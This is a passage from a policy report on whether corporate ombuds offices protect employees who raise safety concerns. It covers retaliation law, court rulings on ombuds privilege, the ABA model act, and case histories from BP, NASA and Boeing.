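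Suppose the engineer talks to the ombudsperson on Monday and her manager dismisses her on Friday. To win a retaliation case, she would typically have to show that a protected disclosure contributed to the decision, and she has not made one. California's SB 497 makes this easier for some whistleblowers by presuming retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity. A dated hotline report could start that period, but a private talk with an ombudsperson probably would not. Some laws don't protect hotline reports either. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations, does not cover those who report only inside the company.

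She can reduce this risk by first talking the problem through with the ombudsperson and then, if she wants protection, sending a dated written report to a recipient on the list.

Whether the company has notice of a concern is less clear once the ombudsperson passes something on. If the ombudsperson asks the release committee's chair whether summaries include raw counts, the company has hardly learned of a specific danger. If the engineer lets the ombudsperson describe the 14 runs, the chair knows about them, and a court might well decide that the company knows too. The company would still not know who raised the concern, which protects the engineer from reprisals but makes it hard to prove later that a reprisal occurred.

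The company can't be certain that its ombuds office will be exempt from the rules on notice either. Under the model law endorsed by the American Bar Association, an ombudsperson is not the company's agent for receiving complaints unless another law expressly requires it. The association warns in its report that without a law like this, a court could treat the ombudsperson as an agent of the company, with the same disclosure duties as everyone else there.

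### Ombuds confidentiality in court

An ombuds privilege would give an ombudsperson a legal right to keep conversations out of court proceedings. American courts have disagreed about whether such a privilege exists, and the two best-known rulings concerned the same ombudsperson, Therese Clemente of the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas.

Mary Kientzy, a security officer, sued the company for sex discrimination after it dismissed her in 1988. She wanted to question Clemente about what company employees had told her, including a member of the disciplinary committee who had since died. In District Court, E.D. Missouri's *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1991), a magistrate judge refused after applying a four-part test:

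1. The people who spoke to the ombudsperson must have believed that their words would stay private.
2. The relationship must depend on confidentiality.
3. Society must have reason to foster the relationship.
4. Disclosure must do more harm to the relationship than good to the lawsuit.

The judge found that Clemente's office met all four conditions. It had received about 4,800 communications since 1985 and had refused to give the company its files on Kientzy. He thought Kientzy could get the evidence she needed by questioning the surviving committee members about the facts, though not about their conversations with Clemente.

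Frank Carman, a manager whom McDonnell Douglas laid off in 1992, sued for age discrimination and asked for the notes of Clemente, the company's ombudsperson. The trial court protected the notes, but the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision in *Frank J. Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1997). The company had offered no evidence that ombudspersons settle disputes better than other methods do, and the figure of 4,800 communications proved little without context. The appeals court also thought the office would keep most of its benefits without a legal privilege, because an ombudsperson could still promise not to tell management what employees said. It believed employees worry far more that an ombudsperson will tell their boss what they said than that it will come out in a future lawsuit.

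That is a reasonable guess about most workplace disputes, and it fits the distrust that AIWI found at AI companies. It is less convincing when someone's safety concern is about a danger that the company may end up in court over. But Carman is the stronger precedent because it binds the federal trial courts in its region, including the one that decided Kientzy's case. California is outside that region, so a court there could decide either way.

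In both cases, the company argued for secrecy and the former employee wanted the ombudsperson's evidence. A privilege would help the engineer if her company's lawyers tried to find out what she had said, but she could not waive it, so it could hurt her if she sued for retaliation and needed the ombudsperson's testimony.

The American Bar Association acknowledges that existing protections are incomplete. Mediation laws cover only some of an ombudsperson's conversations, a charter may not bind the people who use the office, and an ombudsperson who defies a court order risks punishment for contempt. The association proposes the Organizational Ombuds Practices Act, a model law for states to adopt. Under the Act, nobody could compel an ombudsperson to disclose confidential information, including phone logs and appointment records, except in a few cases such as an imminent risk of serious harm.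 The Act would not require employers to open an ombuds office, and an office would qualify only if it had a charter or similar document and followed the profession's four standards.

The American Bar Association's delegates unanimously endorsed the Ombuds Model Act on February 9, 2026, according to the International Ombuds Association. No state appears to have enacted it. Ombuds Blog's *IOA and ABA Form Joint Taskforce for Ombuds Model Act* (2026) reported that in June the two associations were only setting up a taskforce to plan how to promote it. Adoption could take a long time, since only 14 states have passed a comparable model law on mediation from 2001.

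If California adopted the Act, its protection should apply when an employee sues in state court under SB 53. But federal courts use their own privilege rules for claims under federal law, such as Carman's age discrimination suit, so a federal judge could still order an ombudsperson to hand over notes. Routinely destroying notes therefore remains the surest protection.

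## What happened when other industries used ombuds offices for safety concerns

Outsiders have little to study when an ombuds office destroys its notes. The fullest record of an office handling safety concerns comes from the oil company BP, whose ombudsman kept case files, ran investigations and wrote up findings. These practices put BP's office well outside the IOA standards, and its history shows what an office gains and risks by investigating.

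### BP's outside ombudsman

In March 2006 a corroded BP pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's North Slope, spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil. An explosion at the company's Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers a year earlier, and a congressional investigation uncovered reports that BP had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. That September BP hired Stanley Sporkin, a former federal judge, as ombudsman for its American workforce, with a staff of two to run a 24-hour call centre (Beard, 2006, *BP gets an ombudsman*). In an interview reprinted in Ombuds Blog's *Stanley Sporkin Answers Questions About Ombuds* (2011), Sporkin said BP wanted an ombudsman because workers who would not talk to their supervisors had been going to outsiders and public authorities, which "denied the firm an opportunity to fix the matter promptly".

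Employees and contractors could report any suspected breach of the law or of BP's code of conduct, including safety problems, to the ombuds office and could stay anonymous. The office ranked threats to safety or equipment integrity as level 1, matters that might affect safety as level 2 and personnel disputes as level 3. It could then have a third party investigate, brief the person who had complained and recommend changes to BP. BP funded the office under a contract whose terms it kept confidential, and extended the contract twice, the second time to June 2011.

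By February 2010 the office had registered 202 concerns and had 57 investigations open. Retaliation was the largest category among the 112 concerns from Alaska, with 35, according to the Associated Press's *BP Considers Ending Whistleblower Program*. Later that year the total reached 252. Of these, 148 came from Alaska, including 50 specific safety concerns on the North Slope. BP's internal reporting program, OpenTalk, received 874 reports in 2009, but it served the whole company, while the ombudsman served only the United States. Sporkin recommended having an ombudsman alongside a hotline.

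Sporkin described the office's results in a letter to John Minge, the head of BP in Alaska, who needed it to answer questions from Congress. Truthout's *BP's Other Ticking Time Bomb* quotes the letter at length. Sporkin wrote that workers' complaints had led to a new limit on continuous overtime at Prudhoe Bay, where shifts of 16 to 18 hours had become routine. Marc Kovac, a union steward there, thought BP had acted only because it feared that employees would go public.

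Sporkin's main example was a high-pressure gas line that ran close to workers' housing. By his account, a worker told the office in 2008 that BP was putting off an inspection for corrosion. The office intervened, and BP tested the line by other means, repaired several weak spots and completed the inspection in 2009. But Paul Flaherty, an investigator who worked for both BP and the office, said that Stuart Sneed, a contract technician, had raised the problem about two years earlier, that BP managers kept promising to act and did nothing, and that Sneed's employer fired him in 2007. Flaherty agreed that BP acted once Sporkin stepped in, though he could not confirm that the line was now safe because BP had not shown him the data. The office, which had an investigator's evidence and Sporkin's standing as a former judge, does seem to have got results on a serious hazard, but only after Sneed had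 lost his job.

Nobody had contacted BP's ombudsman about the Deepwater Horizon rig before it exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. "I sincerely wish someone (had called) us," Billie Garde, Sporkin's deputy, told the Associated Press.

### Kenneth Abbott and the Atlantis drawings

One concern is unusually well documented in public because a federal regulator published the office's letter about it. Kenneth Abbott, a contractor, handled schedules and budgets for Atlantis, a BP platform floating in more than 7,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. Early in 2009 he complained to the ombudsman's office that BP had broken his contract and dismissed him for defending a woman who had allegedly been harassed. In March, after he had stopped working for BP, he added that Atlantis was operating without certain "as built" drawings, which record how engineers actually installed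 the equipment. In April he sued BP under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf.

Garde's written answer is dated April 13, 2010, more than a year after he raised the problem with the drawings, although she wrote that the office had offered him a briefing long before. In it, the BP Office of the Ombudsman (2010) rejected his claims about the contract and found that raising the problem had not caused any action against him. It upheld his complaint that the project had departed from its own written plan. Other people had worried about the state of the drawings before he arrived and continued to after he left. But the office had not audited the Atlantis documents as a whole, because he had raised the issue only after its first investigation.

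Garde wrote that BP had addressed the departure from the plan in a "Management of Change" document. BP had originally planned to give the operations staff a complete set of documents after the platform started up. In the new document, BP made the existing delay official, and engineers would hand over only drawings that were finished and unlikely to change soon. The office accepted this as an answer.

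Abbott was sure the disorder put people in danger, and in June 2010 he told a congressional subcommittee that Atlantis might be a "ticking time bomb". The federal offshore regulator, BOEMRE, had eight engineers review more than 3,400 drawings and related documents, and its investigators interviewed 29 BP employees and contractors. BOEMRE's *BP's Atlantis Oil and Gas Production Platform* (2011) confirmed that BP's document database was badly organized and its labels confusing. But the platform's crew relied on separate packages of drawings instead. BP had given them these before production began, and people who knew the equipment had checked them. BOEMRE therefore found Abbott's main allegation "without merit". It also concluded that he had not been in a position to judge whether the paperwork affected safety. It cited BP for failing to file drawings of changes to some safety-system components,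 but saw no grounds for suspending production.

Abbott's lawyers then complained that the regulator's investigation was flawed and incomplete. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2013) did not uphold this claim, but it described a divided investigation team. Managers had deliberately limited the work to engineering documents, over the structural engineers' objections. Two of these engineers had also worried that BP staff kept coming into their workspace at BP's Houston headquarters to ask about the investigation, and BOEMRE moved the work to New Orleans.

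The team also disagreed about whether federal rules on platforms and structures covered equipment on the seabed. The structural engineers thought they did, while their managers and the production engineers thought they didn't. If the structural engineers were right, BP may have had to keep as-built drawings that the regulator never required. The inspector general did not resolve the dispute. Representative Raúl Grijalva accused BOEMRE of suppressing critical information, and its former director, Michael Bromwich, denied the accusation, according to House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Federal investigators suppressed safety concerns with BP Atlantis oil platform, lawmaker says*.

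According to the regulator, Abbott was right that the drawings were disorganized but wrong that this created a danger. Reaching that conclusion took a team of engineers with access to BP's records, and even they could not agree on which rules applied. The ombudsman's office had the power to investigate but did not address the technical question. An ombudsperson working on the IOA model would not have tried to answer it, but could have helped Abbott separate his contract dispute from his concerns about the drawings, and told him early on that the regulator was the body to judge those concerns.

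### Accusations against the office, and BP's plan to close it

By 2010 some of the workers BP's ombuds office was supposed to protect had stopped trusting it. Leopold's article for the news site Truthout, *Employees Say BP's Ombudsman's Office Neglected Their Safety, Retaliation Concerns*, reported complaints from workers at Acuren, a contractor that inspected BP's Alaskan pipelines for corrosion. They said the office left cases untouched for months and closed some without a proper investigation. One worker said it had neglected at least 18 concerns.

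The workers also alleged that the office broke confidentiality by giving BP and the head of Acuren's Alaska operations a spreadsheet of Acuren employees' concerns going back to 2007, which included some names. They said the Acuren manager read from it at meetings and announced that he knew who the anonymous complainants were. Leopold reported that Truthout had seen a copy, which supports the claim that the list existed but doesn't show who passed it on. Most of the accusers would not give their names because they feared losing their jobs.

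Garde declined to comment to Leopold, but she had already answered the accusations in a July 9 letter that Acuren mailed to all its employees. She wrote that the office took its promise of confidentiality very seriously and consulted confidential complainants before doing anything that might identify them. She added that colleagues could sometimes guess who had complained because the person had first raised the same issue internally. People close to the office told Leopold that Garde had looked into the accusations herself and found no merit in them, which was unlikely to reassure anyone who blamed her. A BP spokesman said that every concern had been investigated or would be.

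Flaherty broke with the office that August. He wrote to Sporkin, Garde and BP managers that such programs needed "complete independence to protect worker identities and mutual trust". But Glenn Trimmer, a union leader at Prudhoe Bay, told the Associated Press that the office had done some good and that workers were afraid to use OpenTalk.

Whoever was right about the leak, an investigating office will end up with a list like that spreadsheet, because it has to track its cases and tell the company what needs fixing. This is a practical argument for the IOA's rule against permanent confidential records, since an ombudsperson who follows it has no such file to hand over.

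In autumn 2010 BP told the Guardian that it would not keep the office beyond June 2011, according to ProPublica's *BP to Shutter the Safety Watchdog Despite Rise in Employee Concerns*. A spokesman said the company had always meant to move the work into OpenTalk once its internal processes were "sufficiently robust", but BP's spokesman in Alaska told other reporters that the company had not decided. Jeanne Pascal, a former Environmental Protection Agency lawyer who had negotiated with BP, told Truthout she suspected that BP wanted to replace the office with one of its own employees so that it could control what the government learned.

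In August 2011, after the deadline had passed, Ombuds Blog reported that BP had apparently not shut the office. Sporkin was not a BP employee, which workers could take as a sign of independence, but it also left the office clearly vulnerable, because BP could let his contract lapse without having to dismiss him.

### NASA and Boeing

NASA's program is much closer to the IOA model. The agency set it up in 2005, two years after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* recounts that accident investigators found NASA's history and culture had contributed as much to the disaster as any technical failure. NASA's description of the program does not mention Columbia, so a link between the two is plausible but not established.

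Employees, on-site contractors and students at every NASA center can take safety, organizational or mission concerns to an ombudsperson, according to NASA's *What is the Ombuds Office?* The program's rules on records, investigations and notice match the IOA's, but its exceptions to confidentiality also cover crime and damage to property, as well as serious harm to a person. NASA gives no figures there on the program's use or outcomes, so the document is useful as an example of program design but provides little evidence of results.

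Boeing's ombudsperson serves about 1,000 company engineers whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes to check Boeing's work on the agency's behalf. These engineers act for the regulator, but Boeing pays them, an arrangement that came under scrutiny after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. In June 2022, Boeing appointed Mark Fava, an aviation lawyer, to advise them in confidence, according to Ombuds Blog's *Boeing Touts Ombuds in Latest Safety Report* (2024). The ombudsperson was placed under the chief aerospace safety officer, an executive, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022), which gives the office less independence than the IOA asks for. The office also reports twice a year to a committee of the board.

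Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) describes the ombuds office but gives no count of visitors or cases. It does include survey figures on interference with engineers' FAA work, which the ombudsperson is meant to reduce. In 2022, 13.9% of the Boeing engineers who answered said they had perceived interference in the past year. The share fell to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. About two-thirds of more than 900 engineers responded in 2024, so at least 50 people still perceived interference.

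The decline is encouraging, but Boeing made many other changes at the same time. Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* lists a separate reporting line for these engineers, dozens of new senior managers, a revised process for reporting interference and a digital badge that identifies the engineers to colleagues. Fear of retaliation had also begun to ease earlier. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reported that 24.1% worried about retaliation for reporting interference, down from 37.1% in 2019. That survey seems to date from May 2022, the month before Fava's appointment.

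An expert panel ordered by Congress concluded in February 2024 that the new structure still left room for retaliation, particularly in decisions on pay and furloughs, according to FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Two months later, the union SPEEA alleged in *Labor complaint to secure more information* (2024) that managers had punished two of these engineers for insisting that Boeing re-evaluate earlier work on the 777 and 787. Boeing's internal investigation found that the negative reviews the two had received did not amount to interference, according to The Columbian's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*.

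### Measuring an office that keeps no files

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on how they work, commissioned a year-long study of their ombuds offices. *A Reappraisal* (Houk, Rowe and colleagues, 2016) used surveys, interviews, case studies and profiles of individual offices to distinguish the kinds of federal ombuds office, find what they had in common, identify promising practices and build a framework for comparing them. According to Ombuds Blog's *ACUS Finalizes Recommendation on Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies* (2016), ACUS found "ample evidence of benefits" to agencies and the public, and urged Congress and the president to create and fund more ombuds offices.

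Those methods can show what ombudspersons do and whether the people around them find it valuable, but not whether an agency had fewer accidents than it would have had without an ombuds office. The study also covered offices of many kinds, most of which probably have little to do with engineering hazards. Mary Rowe, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the defence of the profession's four standards discussed earlier. She brought an expert's knowledge of the work, but her role in defending those standards is also a reason to want a second opinion from outside the profession.

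Outsiders can't easily check an ombudsperson's success stories. An office can count its visits and sort them by subject, but without names nobody can ask visitors a year later what happened. Reporters could challenge Sporkin's version of the gas-line case because he had put it in writing and Flaherty was willing to contradict it. An IOA office would probably not have left them a document or a witness.

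Prevented harm is even harder to count. If BP repairs a corroded pipe and it doesn't burst, the pipe might have held for another ten years without the repair. And if someone files a formal report after visiting the ombuds office, any resulting repair will be counted among the hotline's results rather than the office's.

Even the number of visits is hard to interpret. Concerns brought to BP's ombudsman rose almost fourfold between the office's opening and 2009. Workers may have come to trust the office, or conditions may have got worse. Part of the increase may also reflect the fact that the first year was only a few months long. The 220% rise in reports to Boeing's hotline from 2023 to 2024 is also hard to interpret. The company treats it as a sign of progress, but a panel had blown out of a 737 in flight in January 2024, and Boeing was urging everyone to speak up.

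Companies could gather better evidence without breaching confidentiality. Starting before the office opens, a company could ask all its employees, including those who never visit the ombudsperson, whether they have held back a safety concern in the past year and why. Boeing's annual survey comes close to this, but it can't separate the ombudsperson's effect from those of the many other reforms introduced at the same time. A company with several sites could open the office at half of them first and compare the answers a year later. That comparison would still show only whether employees had become more willing to speak up, because disasters on the scale of Deepwater Horizon are too rare to compare from one year to the next.
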